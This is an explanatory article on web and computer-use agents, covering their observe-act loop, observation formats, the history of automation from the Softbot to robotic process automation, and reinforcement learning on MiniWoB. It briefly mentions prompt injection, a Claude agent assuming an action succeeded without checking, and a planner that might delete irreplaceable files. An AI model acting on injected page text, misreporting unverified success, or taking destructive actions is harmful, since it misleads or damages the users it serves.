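# Autonomous web agents for routine computer tasks: the history of the goal and where it stands

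## What does a web agent do, step by step?

A web agent is a program that works toward a user's goal by operating websites over many steps. The user states the goal in ordinary language, and the program works through the pages a person would use, following links, filling in forms and reading the results. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole computer, including the browser, desktop programs and files. Both usually work through the graphical interface, meaning the windows, buttons and fields that a person sees and clicks.

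Current systems choose actions using a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it. *Efficient GUI Agents* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, which handles language and reasoning, from the agent, which is the whole system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, updates its internal state and selects actions toward a goal.

### One errand from start to finish

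Suppose a patient types, "Move my dentist appointment from Tuesday 9 March to Thursday 11 March, in the morning, and email Sam the new time." The patient has already logged in to the clinic's website and a webmail account in the agent's browser.

The agent first observes the browser, which shows the clinic's home page with a link labelled "My appointments". It clicks the link, a new page loads, and it observes again. This page lists one booking, Tuesday 9 March at 14:00, with two buttons beside it, "Change" and "Cancel". The agent clicks "Change" and gets a form. The free times, 09:30 and 15:00, appear only after it sets the day to 11 March. It picks 09:30 and clicks "Confirm change". The next page reads "Your appointment has been moved", which is the agent's only evidence that the click worked. It then opens the webmail, starts a message, enters Sam's address and a line with the new time,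 and presses "Send". Finally, it gives the patient a short report and stops.

That comes to about a dozen actions. Nobody wrote them down in advance, and nobody could have written them all down, because the free times were unknown until the agent had set the day. This cycle of observing, choosing an action, acting and observing again is called the observe-act loop.

The model cannot operate the browser itself, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer guide to screen control by its Claude models, describes a loop in which the model requests an action, such as a left click at a given position, and the developer's program performs it and sends back the result, often with a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies without requesting an action or the loop reaches a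 limit on the number of rounds. The model can also request several actions at once, such as a click in a field followed by some typing. The harness should run these in order and drop the rest if one fails, since typing after a failed click would put the text into whatever field was active. Modern harnesses also add planning and checking.

### What the agent observes

Agents usually receive a page in one of three formats, or a mixture of them. The clinic's form for changing an appointment, just after the agent has set the day, can serve as an example.

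A screenshot shows the form as a person would see it. *Weblica* (2026), a system for training web agents, gives the agent little more than a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels and the page's address.

The DOM (Document Object Model) is the tree of elements from which a browser builds a web page. Written out as HTML, the markup language of the web, the form might look like this:

```html
<div class="card shadow-lg">
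  <h2>Change appointment</h2>
  <label for="d">Day</label>
  <select id="d">
    <option>Tue 9 March</option>
    <option selected>Thu 11 March</option>
  </select>
  <label for="t">Time</label>
  <select id="t">
    <option>09:30</option>
    <option>15:00</option>
  </select>
  <button class="btn btn-blue">Confirm change</button>
</div>
```

The accessibility tree is a simplified list of the page's elements, which browsers derive from the DOM for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. According to MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a page in a reference work for web developers, each entry can have a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (a ticked box, for example). For the same form, an agent might receive:

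```
heading "Change appointment" [1]
combobox "Day": "Thu 11 March" [2]
combobox "Time": "09:30" [3]
button "Confirm change" [4]
```

The harness adds the numbers in brackets so that the model can refer to an element.

The main objection to the raw DOM is its length. Bai and colleagues cite one web-agent project in which the DOM reached 800,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), much of it decoration and layout. Accessibility trees are shorter, but developers still have to decide how much to keep. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) describes a rich and a simple version of the tree for the same shop-management page. The rich version includes details such as whether a button opens a menu, but its length makes training harder.

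Screenshots preserve colour and layout, and they show things the tree lacks. If the clinic's website drew its calendar as a single graphic, the tree might have no entry for 11 March. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the company's guide for tasks that stay inside web pages, therefore recommends the tree where a page has a usable one, and screenshots for drawn graphics, embedded video and remote desktops.

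### What the agent can do

The list of actions is short and has changed little since Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built a set of working practice websites and tested agents on them. Anthropic's current desktop tool has 17 actions, many of them variants of a mouse click. The ones that matter most are these:

| Action | In the dentist errand |
|---|---|
| Go to a page | Open the webmail address |
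| Click on an element | Click [4], "Confirm change" |
| Click at a position | Click 640 pixels from the left, 600 from the top |
| Type | Enter Sam's address |
| Scroll | Bring the lower half of the form into view |
| Stop and report | End the run and give the patient the new time |

After deciding to press "Confirm change", the agent must find the right element or screen position for that action. This step is called grounding, and people hardly notice it. If the page's elements are in a numbered list, the model only has to pick the right number. Once the page changes substantially, the harness must reject old numbers and the model has to read the page again.

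A model that works from a screenshot has to produce coordinates for each click. In *SCALECUA* (2026), a training method for computer-use agents, the model places its clicks on a grid of 1000 by 1000, and the harness rescales them to a screen of 1280 by 800 pixels, so the grid point (500, 750) becomes the pixel (640, 600). In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) use a separate model to turn a phrase such as "blue submit button" into a position. They point out that even a small error can miss the target. On the clinic's page, where "Change" is beside "Cancel", a small error could also hit the wrong target.

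### The task in symbols

Researchers define the task in nearly the same way across papers. The version here follows Zhou and colleagues but makes the hidden state explicit, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*.

- *x* is the instruction, here the patient's sentence.
- *sₜ* is the state of the computer and the websites after *t* actions. It includes things the agent never sees, such as the clinic's database.
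- *oₜ* is the observation: the screenshot, DOM or accessibility tree that the agent receives at that point.
- *aₜ* is the action the agent takes next.
- *π* is the policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action.
- *T* is the transition rule, which determines how an action changes the state.
- *R* is the success test, worth 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

One turn of the loop is then:

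*aₜ* ~ *π*(*x*, *o₀*, *a₀*, *o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ*)

*sₜ₊₁* ~ *T*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The model assigns probabilities to possible actions and samples one, so the same agent can behave differently on two runs of the same task. A website's response to an action can also vary. Zhou and colleagues treat *T* as fixed, which suits practice sites on their own machines, while Hu and colleagues treat it as partly random because of network delays and pages that load piece by piece. This setup is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees *oₜ* but not *sₜ*. For example, the form may still offer 09:30 after another patient has taken that slot.

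Because a single observation leaves so much out, the policy takes in the whole history. In practice that history soon grows too long, so harnesses keep a shortened memory instead. The errand requires memory because the time 09:30 appears on the clinic's page, and the agent has to write it into an email several steps later, when that page is gone. Most agents also write out some reasoning before each action. *AMBER* (Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this reasoning changes nothing on the page. It only influences the next action.

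An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it saw and did on one task. The success test *R* may use that record, but an execution-based check, which tests the final state of the files, database or page after the agent stops, is more dependable. For an instruction to place an order, Zhou and colleagues check whether an order exists. For the errand, the check would look for a booking on the morning of 11 March, no booking left on 9 March, and a sent email to Sam with the right time. An agent that moved the appointment but didn't send the email would meet two of these three checkpoints, for a partial score of two thirds. It would fail under full completion, which requires all three. When researchers can't inspect the database, they often use a model judge, a language model that reads the trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded.

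### How an agent learns which action to choose

Imitation learning trains a model to copy the actions in recorded human demonstrations or, increasingly, in recorded runs of a stronger agent. Given fifty recordings of people moving appointments, the model learns which click tends to follow which page. The recordings mostly show things going well, so one wrong click can take the agent to a page that no demonstration covered, where it is more likely to err again. Hu and colleagues give the standard result that, with an error rate of *ε* per step, the total error over *H* steps can grow as *H*²*ε* in the worst case, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error.

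Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model attempts the task many times, the success test gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. This method needs no demonstrations, and the model can find ways to do the task that no person showed it, but it needs some successes to learn from.

That is a problem when the reward is sparse, meaning that it comes only when a whole task is finished. If a task takes eight clicks, and only one of the 20 elements on each page is right, an untrained agent clicking at random would succeed about once in 25 billion attempts. Savadikar and colleagues use a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If every attempt in the group fails, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Sparse reward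 was already a problem for researchers working on MiniWoB, a collection of very small practice web pages. A common remedy is to combine imitation with reinforcement learning. Savadikar and colleagues began with imitation because they found reinforcement learning unstable when they applied it directly.

### Scripts, chatbots and APIs

A chatbot that only answers could tell the patient how to move the appointment and draft the email, but the booking would stay on 9 March until the patient carried out the remaining steps.

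With a fixed script, a programmer writes down the steps once (open this address, click the element with this label, set this field) and the computer repeats them exactly. This is hard to beat on a stable page. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent at fetching breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal for 69 patients. Each ran twice, a week apart. The script took 16 seconds per patient and the agent 207. Each report cost 3 cents with the script and about 19 with the agent. Over the two rounds, the script collected all 142 reports it should have, while the agent missed five, all in the first round. The portal's layout stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test the agent's supposed advantage in coping with change. The agent also ran on a small, older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite. Still, the script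 was the better choice for a clinic with one portal and one repeated chore.

An API is an interface that lets one program send commands to another without using the screen. If the clinic had one, a single command with the booking number and the new time could replace all the clicking on its website. A language model can also send such commands in the same observe-act loop, so only the interface differs.

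Screen control was once much less accurate, but the gap has narrowed. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested the same model with each kind of access to the same software on four sets of tasks, including finding a way through a 3D building and marking objects in a video. The scores differed by at most four points, and screen control scored higher on two of the four sets. Aggarwal and Welleck built the software for these tasks, so the results may be somewhat more favorable to screen control than they would be on an ordinary clinic's website.

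### Why use the screen, and why it is hard

The main argument for using the screen is that it gives an agent access to more software. Most software is made for people to look at, and much of it has no API, including a good deal of older software in finance and healthcare. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) points out that even where an API exists, a program can call only the functions the developers chose to expose. The clinic might let other programs read its calendar but not change it. An agent that works through the screen can in principle use any software a person can, with no special arrangement for each site.

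But the design of web pages changes over time. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs from different eras of the web, keeping the tasks and data the same. Agents that relied on screenshots were vulnerable to the design changes, and agents that read the page as text became brittle after training on a single design. Training on a stronger agent's recorded runs across several designs, including its written plans and notes, raised one small model's success rate from 20.4% to 37.7%, though it still failed most of the tasks.

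Some actions are also irreversible. Nobody can unsend the email to Sam, and if the agent presses "Cancel" by mistake, another patient may take the slot before anyone notices. Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they wrongly treat text in a page, email or file as an instruction. Anthropic advises developers who want a person to approve important steps to seek that approval before each action, because a model that requests several actions at once can complete the whole operation in one round.

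Errors also carry forward to later steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can never recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step task about 67% of the time and a 50-step task about 36% of the time. Real agents do recover from mistakes if they notice them, but Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result. In the errand, the agent could click "Confirm change", fail to notice that the click didn't register, and email Sam about an appointment the clinic does not have.

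## How were computer tasks automated before agents could learn?

In the early 1990s, people still did much of their work online by typing commands to copy files, send mail or look someone up. The first programs built to carry out a user's goal on the internet issued the same commands instead of using what was displayed on a screen, and the hard part was deciding which command to run next.

### The Internet Softbot

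*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994), from the University of Washington, described a "software robot" that took a goal from the user and worked out the commands itself. The user filled in a form, which the softbot turned into a logical formula. It did not understand ordinary language. One example is a request to send someone called Mitchell, at Carnegie Mellon University, every budget memo that does not contain the word "draft".

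A planner then searched for a sequence of commands that would make the formula true. It drew on a library in which programmers had described each command by its preconditions (what must hold before it runs) and its effects (what holds afterwards). Slightly simplified, the entry for netfind, a service for finding people's email addresses, comes to this:

```
Action:         netfind(person)
Preconditions:  first name and last name known
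                city or institution known
                a netfind server known
Effects:        user name and machine known
```

The user name and machine together make an email address. Suppose the user wants the address of a researcher, David McAllester. The planner can work backward from the goal:

1. Netfind has the right effect, so it becomes the last step of the plan.
2. The request supplies both names, and the softbot already has a server on record. The institution is missing, so finding it becomes a new goal.
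3. A search of bibliographic databases can turn up a technical report by McAllester, and the report names his institution. The search needs only his name, so it goes before netfind.
4. No precondition is left open. The softbot runs the search, reads off the institution and passes it to netfind.

If one database had no such report, the softbot backtracked and tried another. Its advantage over a fixed script was that nobody had to write this program in advance.

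Etzioni and Weld could cite proofs that planners of this kind find a plan whenever one exists, and that the plan reaches its goal. The proofs assume that the library is correct, and they don't rule out harm along the way. If told to bring disk use below 90%, the softbot might delete irreplaceable files. Etzioni and Weld wanted it to refuse destructive changes, but they had not yet built that safeguard.

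The library was the larger obstacle, because someone had to write a logical model of each new service before the softbot could use it. The dentist errand, for example, would need an entry for "change appointment" at that particular clinic. Shaked and Weld (2003) wrote that the area had seen little activity after the Softbot until the Semantic Web, an effort to publish web content in a form that programs could interpret. People also had to write the Semantic Web's descriptions of web services, which listed inputs and outputs, much like preconditions and effects.

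### Programming by demonstration

Other researchers let users show the computer what to do, an approach they called programming by demonstration. They wanted to give people who could not program some of the benefits of programming. The idea was already old when Allen Cypher's collection *Watch What I Do* appeared in 1993. In its foreword, the computer scientist Alan Kay names Teitelman's PILOT as perhaps the earliest such system.

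The simplest version is a macro, which records a person's clicks and keystrokes and replays them. In *Eager*, his own chapter of the book, Cypher explained why macros so often failed. The macro programs of the time stored a click as a position on the screen, so if the user moved an icon, the macro clicked where the icon used to be. Macros also could not generalize. A macro that had selected "William" in "Dear William" could not select "Ms. Atkins" in the next letter.

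Cypher's program, Eager, ran on Macintosh computers and detected repeated actions. Suppose a user is making a numbered list of the subjects from a stack of messages. She copies the first subject, types "1." and pastes, then does the same for the second message with "2.". Eager compares each new action with earlier ones and treats two as similar if they apply the same command to objects that fit a pattern, such as card 2 and card 3, or Tuesday and Wednesday. Once every action in one round has a match in the next, an icon appears, and Eager highlights in green what it predicts the user will select next. If the predictions look right, she clicks the icon and Eager finishes the list.

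Seven people tried Eager on three repetitive tasks each, with no explanation of what it was. They did the task correctly in 17 of the 21 cases, and Eager found the pattern in all 17, even when people varied their method from one round to the next. Six of the seven worked out that they could click the icon. But all seven were uncomfortable giving up control when Eager took over, so Cypher added a backup copy of the user's work and a mode in which the user approves each step before it runs.

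Cypher chose tasks that repeat, so the result doesn't show how often such tasks come up in ordinary work. Eager also required changes to HyperCard, the Apple program in which people did the tasks, so that it would report which button the user had clicked, such as "Phone", and not just the position of the click.

### Should software act for people at all?

The discomfort of Eager's users was part of a larger dispute. Most software of the time relied on direct manipulation, in which a person points at visible objects and changes them step by step, for example by dragging a file into a folder. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory criticized this style in "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload" (1994). In a passage reproduced by Elon University, she objected that users had to start every task and monitor every event, and argued that this would have to change if untrained people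 were to use computers and networks effectively. She proposed that the person and the software both be able to take the initiative, an approach that *Agents*, Brandeis University's lecture notes on the article, calls "indirect management".

Maes's agents did learn, in a limited way. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) described one that learned by imitating the user, receiving corrections and training on made-up examples. *Intelligent Software* (1995), from the same laboratory, describes a user who always forwards messages containing the word "meeting" to an assistant. After seeing this enough times, the agent might offer to forward such messages automatically.

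The University of Calgary's *Criteria for Building Interface Agents* explains how such an agent predicts what the user will do. The agent stores past situations along with the user's action in each. When a new message arrives, it computes the message's distance from each stored situation, as a weighted sum of the differences between their fields, and predicts an action from the nearest. Its confidence depends on how many situations it has stored and how close they are. The user sets two thresholds, one for suggesting an action and a higher one for carrying it out. The agent learns one person's habits in a program that its developers have already connected it to, but not how to operate an unfamiliar program.

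Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, debated Maes at two conferences in 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman's central concern was that people would take responsibility for what a computer did only if they could see their options, predict the result of each action and reverse it. In cockpits and nuclear control rooms, he said, operators who can't predict an automatic system switch it off in an emergency, when it might have helped them. He also thought agents would miss things that people see at a glance. His group had plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders on one screen, and some odd lines in the plot turned out to be drug arrests that had all come in on the same day. Nobody would have thought to program an agent to look for that pattern.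 The press release for CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, made the psychological argument that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

Maes answered that Shneiderman's displays suited professionals with well-organized data, but the web was disorganized and always changing, and many of its users had no training. She also argued that a better interface does not always stop busy people from delegating. She would not fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so. Her group's Kasbah project let a person tell an agent to sell a used CD within two months, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9. She agreed that delegating meant giving up some control, but found that acceptable if the job was done more or less right and it saved time.

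The two agreed more by the end. Shneiderman accepted adaptive methods beneath a predictable interface, and Maes insisted that agents complement direct manipulation and that users must be able to understand and bypass them. When an audience member asked about medical and cockpit systems, Maes said she had concentrated on tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Moving an appointment and emailing Sam is not that sort of task, so Shneiderman's objections apply more strongly to today's web agents than to most of the agents Maes was defending.

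### CoScripter: recordings that people can read

A decade later, researchers at IBM found a compromise in which the user could read every step before the computer took it. Their system, CoScripter, was an add-on for the Firefox browser. It recorded what a person did on a website as lines of near-English and could then carry out those lines itself. A script for part of the dentist errand might look like this:

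```
go to the clinic's home page
click the "My appointments" link
click the "Change" button
select "Thu 11 March" from the "Day" list
you choose a time from the "Time" list
click the "Confirm change" button
```

The word "you" in the fifth line made CoScripter pause until the person had done that step. Users could keep personal details, such as a phone number, in a separate list so that the same script worked for different people. A shared website let them run and edit each other's scripts. Plain wording also made mistakes easier to find. In *the social scripting continuum*, Udell (2007) tried a script for updating a Facebook status and reported that its fourth step had originally said "Password" instead of "Login".

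Leshed, Haber and colleagues (2008) studied the use of *CoScripter* inside a large corporation over more than ten months. They first interviewed 18 employees about their work. Fourteen described using the same online expense system, and 13 said they learned procedures by trial and error, so there seemed to be many procedures worth recording and sharing.

Most people who tried CoScripter did not keep using it. Of the 601 who tried it, 54 were active users at the time of the study, meaning that they had run scripts at least five times, over a week or more, and at least once in the past two months. Another 43 had been active but stopped, and the remaining 504 never became active users. Leshed and colleagues were impressed that 54 people had taken it up voluntarily, which is fair for an experimental tool.

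Researchers emailed everyone who had stopped using CoScripter, and 23 of the 30 who replied gave reasons to do with the tool. Ten described unreliable behavior, such as trouble with pop-up windows. Seven said their jobs had too few suitable tasks, and five needed features it lacked, such as repeating a step or choosing between two steps. Few of the former users replied, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but eight regular users raised the same complaints in interviews. Four of them had seen CoScripter misinterpret its instructions. For example, if a script's instruction was to click the "Health" link and the page had no such link, CoScripter might click a different link and continue.

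### PLOW: showing and explaining

A recording also leaves out the reasons for each step. If someone picks 09:30 because she wants the earliest morning slot, the recording contains only 09:30. Allen, Chambers and colleagues (2007), in *PLOW*, tried to recover the reasons by having the teacher talk while demonstrating a task in the browser. PLOW combined a parser, which worked out the grammar and meaning of each sentence, with a record of which DOM elements the teacher had used. From one demonstration of how to find hotels near an address, it drew conclusions like these:

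| The teacher says | PLOW's interpretation | Clue |
|---|---|---|
| "find hotels near an address" | The address is an input that changes each time | "an" |
| "Put hotels here", while typing "hotels" | The word is fixed text | The speech matches the typing |
| "Put the zip code here" | The value comes from the address | "the", plus stored knowledge that addresses have zip codes |

PLOW found fields in a similar way. When a teacher said "Put the name here" and clicked on a box, PLOW searched the nearby part of the DOM for a related label, found "Author's name", and stored a rule for finding a box by its label. With that rule, it could find other boxes on the same site, such as the one for the book's title. In a separate test, PLOW learned to find one tab on a bookseller's site and then found the other tabs 95% of the time at Barnes & Noble and 98% at Amazon.

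To teach PLOW a loop, the teacher highlighted a list of results and pointed out the hotel name in one of them. PLOW then tried to extract the name from all the others, and the teacher could correct any errors. The teacher could also give a stopping rule, such as "until the distance is greater than 2 miles".

Independent evaluators tested PLOW in August 2006 with 16 people, who could also choose from three other teachable systems. One learned only by watching, one was built around a graphical editor, and one required detailed knowledge of HTML. The participants had one working day to teach any of ten tasks that the developers had never seen, such as finding the most expensive purchase approved between two dates. Thirteen of the 16 used PLOW at least once, and eight used the next most popular system. The participants taught 55 tasks in all, 30 of them with PLOW. When the evaluators ran the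 taught tasks on new inputs, those taught with PLOW had the highest average score, 2.2 out of 4.

People chose both the task and the system, so the four systems weren't scored on equal work. The preference for PLOW is clearer. But 16 people spent a full day teaching little more than three tasks each, and Allen and colleagues acknowledged that this preference didn't mean any of the systems was easy to use.

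### Robotic process automation

From the 2000s, companies such as Blue Prism, UiPath and Automation Anywhere sold businesses tools for scripting office software through its graphical interface. The industry named this robotic process automation, where "robot" means a software program. A typical script opens an emailed invoice, copies the amount into an accounting system, presses "Save" and moves on to the next invoice.

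A script has to find the "Save" button every time it runs, so its author stores a description of the button, known as a selector. The clinic's "Confirm change" button shows the options, and how each of them fails:

| What the script stores | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| A position on the screen | A new banner pushes the form down |
| A small picture of the button | The clinic changes the button's color |
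| The label "Confirm change" | The clinic renames the button "Save" |
| The style name `btn-blue` in the HTML | A designer renames the style |
| "The first button after the Time list" | A new button appears in front of it |

A script can combine several of these selectors, which protects against some changes but not against a thorough redesign. A patient would barely notice if "Confirm change" became "Save", but the script can only look for an element that matches its stored description. If it finds none, it stops, and someone has to repair it. Matching the wrong element is worse. If the clinic puts "Cancel appointment" directly after the list of times, a script that uses the last selector in the table will cancel the booking.

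A script saves time only if it runs often enough to make up for the hours spent building and repairing it. Suppose a script takes 40 hours to build and test and saves five minutes per run, figures that are invented but plausible. It would take 480 runs to make up for that work, and another 48 to make up for each four-hour repair. A patient who moves two dentist appointments a year would need 240 years to reach 480 runs, while an insurer that processes 200 claims a day would get there in under three days and could still save time after many repairs.

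Scripting spread despite its fragility, largely because large offices have many chores that people repeat hundreds of times a day, often in old programs without an API. A script uses the same screens and logins as the staff, so nobody has to rebuild those programs. As long as the screens don't change, it is also fast and accurate, as Schulz and colleagues found. Automating rarer chores is less likely to be worth the money. Leshed and colleagues thought businesses were unlikely to pay for automating every task, because there are too many tasks and they change too often.

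### A person for every new task

None of these systems could take an instruction for an unfamiliar website and work out the clicks. The Softbot came closest to planning for itself, since it could combine commands in ways nobody had foreseen, but only commands already in its library. PLOW could apply a rule from one tab to another on the same site, but someone still had to teach it each new kind of task. Sharing scripts did not remove the work either. One CoScripter user found a colleague's script for checking voicemail but had to copy and rewrite it because his country's voicemail ran on a different web application.

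So the work of automation grew with the number of sites and tasks, and people still did by hand the tasks that came up only once or twice. Reducing that work would take a program that could read an unfamiliar page and choose a sensible action without being scripted or taught for that page. In the late 2010s, researchers tried to train such a program with rewards, starting with web pages much simpler than the clinic's.

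## What did reinforcement learning achieve on MiniWoB, and where did it stop?

Researchers used rewards to teach a program to operate Windows before they tried the method on web pages. In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions* (2009), Branavan, Chen and colleagues at MIT built a program that carried out Microsoft's help articles, such as one on deleting a temporary folder, in Windows 2000. The program had to work out which words described an action and which object on the screen they referred to, but it didn't have to plan, because the articles already listed the steps. The average article required about 10 actions, with about 27 choices for each.

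The program gave every possible action *a* a probability:

*p*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*θ* · *φ*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*θ* · *φ*(*s*, *a′*))

Here *s* is the current state of the screen and the text, and the sum runs over all possible actions *a′*. *φ*(*s*, *a*) is a list of 4,438 features, such as how closely a word in the sentence resembles a button's label, and *θ* holds the weight of each feature. After each attempt, training adjusted the weights according to the reward.

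Checking whether the computer problem was fixed would have been difficult, so Branavan and colleagues used a cruder reward, based on whether the next sentence of the article mentioned something visible on the screen, such as the "Run..." menu item. A match meant the program was probably still on track. If nothing matched, the program had probably gone wrong earlier, and the reward was −1.

On 40 new articles, the program got every action right in 37.5% of them. A version trained on correct actions that people had written out for all 70 training articles managed 52.5%, and one given correct actions for only 20 articles managed 47.5%. Always left-clicking the first object named in each sentence gave 10%. The crude reward therefore helped a good deal, but it depended on having written steps to check against, which a request to move a dentist appointment doesn't provide.

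### The web as a video game

By 2016, reinforcement learning had produced programs that played Atari games from the screen and one that beat the world champion at Go. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) was a platform meant to extend this approach to anything a person can do at a computer. The agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back keystrokes and mouse actions, so a game or website needed no special connection. The first release had about a thousand environments, mostly small Flash games.

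OpenAI complained that existing agents each started from nothing and acted at random through tens of millions of trials. It hoped that an agent trained on many games and websites could reuse that experience on new ones. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that the most important product of Universe would be general-purpose algorithms that could do this. His colleague Jack Clark argued in his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2016), that environments and computation were becoming more important to AI than fixed datasets.

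The web offered far more useful tasks than games did. OpenAI suggested that later agents might manage a user's email or calendar, a job close to the dentist errand. But games are easier to practice on because they keep score, restart on demand and do no harm when the agent loses a million times. The clinic's website has no score, and every practice booking would take a real slot from another patient.

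### World of Bits

In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) tried to give web tasks these properties of a game, using three kinds of task.

The MiniWoB pages, short for Mini World of Bits, were the simplest. Each is 160 by 210 pixels, the size of an Atari game screen, and comes with an instruction and code that checks the result. The tasks range from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a pretend email program. The public release had 80 of them. OpenAI compared MiniWoB to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to test image-recognition methods before moving to harder pictures.

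Other tasks used real websites, including an airline's flight-booking form. Shi and colleagues recorded what the site sent to the browser and replayed it for the agent, so that the page stayed the same between runs and the agent made no real bookings. For the third kind, crowdworkers wrote questions that a person could answer on a real website and recorded themselves finding the answer with a keyboard and mouse. Shi and colleagues stored those sites in the same way. The stored sites only approximate the live web, since an agent that leaves the recorded path may request a page that nobody saved.

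The agents worked mainly from pixels, with extra marks where text on the page matched the instruction. They first learned to imitate people from about 10 minutes of demonstrations per MiniWoB task, then trained by reinforcement learning.

Agents trained with reinforcement learning completed a range of MiniWoB tasks but stayed well below human performance. People can do many of these tasks well without practice. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) note in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* that imitation alone had solved only 5% more of the tasks than random actions. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) report in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that the best agent averaged a reward of 0.57 out of 1 on the Alaska Airlines form, where partly correct answers earned part of the reward. That agent had about 80 demonstrations of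 the form to learn from.

### The odds of a lucky form

The main obstacle was sparse reward. Suppose that the clinic's form takes three steps, setting the day, picking the time and clicking "Confirm change", and that the page offers 20 possible actions at each step, of which one is right. An agent that acts at random succeeds with probability

(1/20)³ = 1/8,000.

Each further step divides the chance by 20. The last column of this table assumes one action per second in a single browser.

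| Steps | Chance of success | Average time to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 6 months |
| 8 | 1 in 26 billion | 6,500 years |
| 11 | 1 in 200 trillion | 71 million years |

Running a thousand browsers at once makes a five-step task easy, but an eleven-step task would still take about 71,000 years. Nearly correct attempts don't help, because one that sets the right day and time but then clicks "Cancel" gets the same reward as one that clicks on the background.

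Some forms are a little easier than this, because the user can fill in the fields in any order. Others are much harder, such as the Alaska Airlines form, which had over 200 elements and took at least 11 actions. Liu and colleagues estimated that a random agent had less than a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of getting any positive reward on it. Partial credit didn't help much, because the agent got it only after filling in every required field.

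Limiting the choices at each step greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. With three sensible actions per step instead of 20, the three-step form takes 27 attempts on average and an eight-step form about 6,600.

### Workflow-guided exploration

Liu and colleagues used demonstrations to make that reduction. A network that copies a few demonstrations tends to memorize their details, so they used the demonstrations only to decide which actions were worth trying. On the clinic's website, the method would work like this:

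1. A person moves one appointment, and the software records each action. The first is a click on "Change", beside the booking for Tuesday 9 March.
2. For each action, the software lists descriptions that fit it. This click fits "click any button", "click an element with the text 'Change'" and "click an element near the text 'Tuesday 9 March'". A sequence with one description for each step is called a workflow, and a single demonstration produces many of them.
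3. The software tries to move other appointments. At each step it picks a description, then picks at random among the actions that fit it. When an attempt succeeds, the descriptions it used become more likely. "Click any button" often hits "Cancel", and "near 'Tuesday 9 March'" fails for a patient with a booking on another day, so the software comes to prefer the description that mentions "Change".
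4. The successful attempts go into a store, and a neural network trains on them and on further attempts of its own. This network is the finished agent.

In symbols, the chance of trying action *a* at step *t* is

*P*(*a*) = Σ *π*(*z* | *d*, *t*) × 1/|*z*(*s*)|,

where the sum runs over the descriptions *z* that allow *a*, *d* is the demonstration, and |*z*(*s*)| is the number of actions on the current page that fit *z*. The probability *π* of picking a description depends on the demonstration and the step number but not on the page. This leaves few numbers to learn, though it also makes the workflows too rigid to use alone. On a form whose layout kept changing, they succeeded 9% of the time, while the network trained on their successes reached 100%.

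Liu and colleagues also created MiniWoB++, which added harder tasks to the original set. The table compares two ways of training the same network, each with 10 demonstrations.

| Task | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Workflow-guided |
|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 0% | 84% |
| Tick boxes named by synonyms | 51% | 94% |
| Do a task in an email inbox | 43% | 99% |
| Act on a set number of matching posts | 2% | 42% |
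| Act on all matching posts | 1% | 0% |

The network that started with imitation learning often pressed "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration included that click, while the boxes to tick varied. It sometimes ticked and unticked the same box repeatedly.

The paper reports that workflow-guided exploration improved sample efficiency more than a hundredfold, counting human demonstrations rather than the agent's own attempts at a task. On several of the hardest tasks, it earned more reward with 10 demonstrations than imitation followed by reinforcement learning did with 1,000.

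With one demonstration, the agent earned an average reward of 0.97 on the Alaska Airlines form, compared with the earlier 0.57. On a harder version, which added choices such as the number of passengers and the type of seat, it earned 0.86 with 10 demonstrations. The page was still a copy, with a small program in place of the airline's server and the date fixed at 1 March 2017. The agent could only click on elements and type text taken from the goal, so Liu and colleagues tested only 40 of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks. Some of the others required skills such as solving algebra problems.

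### Learning without demonstrations

Jia, Kiros and Ba (2019), in *DOM-Q-NET*, used no demonstrations. Their agent estimated the value of an action (the reward likely to follow from it) by adding three scores: one for the element to use, one for the word of the instruction to type, and one for whether to click or type. A page with 60 elements and an 18-word instruction has over 1,000 combinations of element and word, but scoring the three parts separately takes only 80 numbers.

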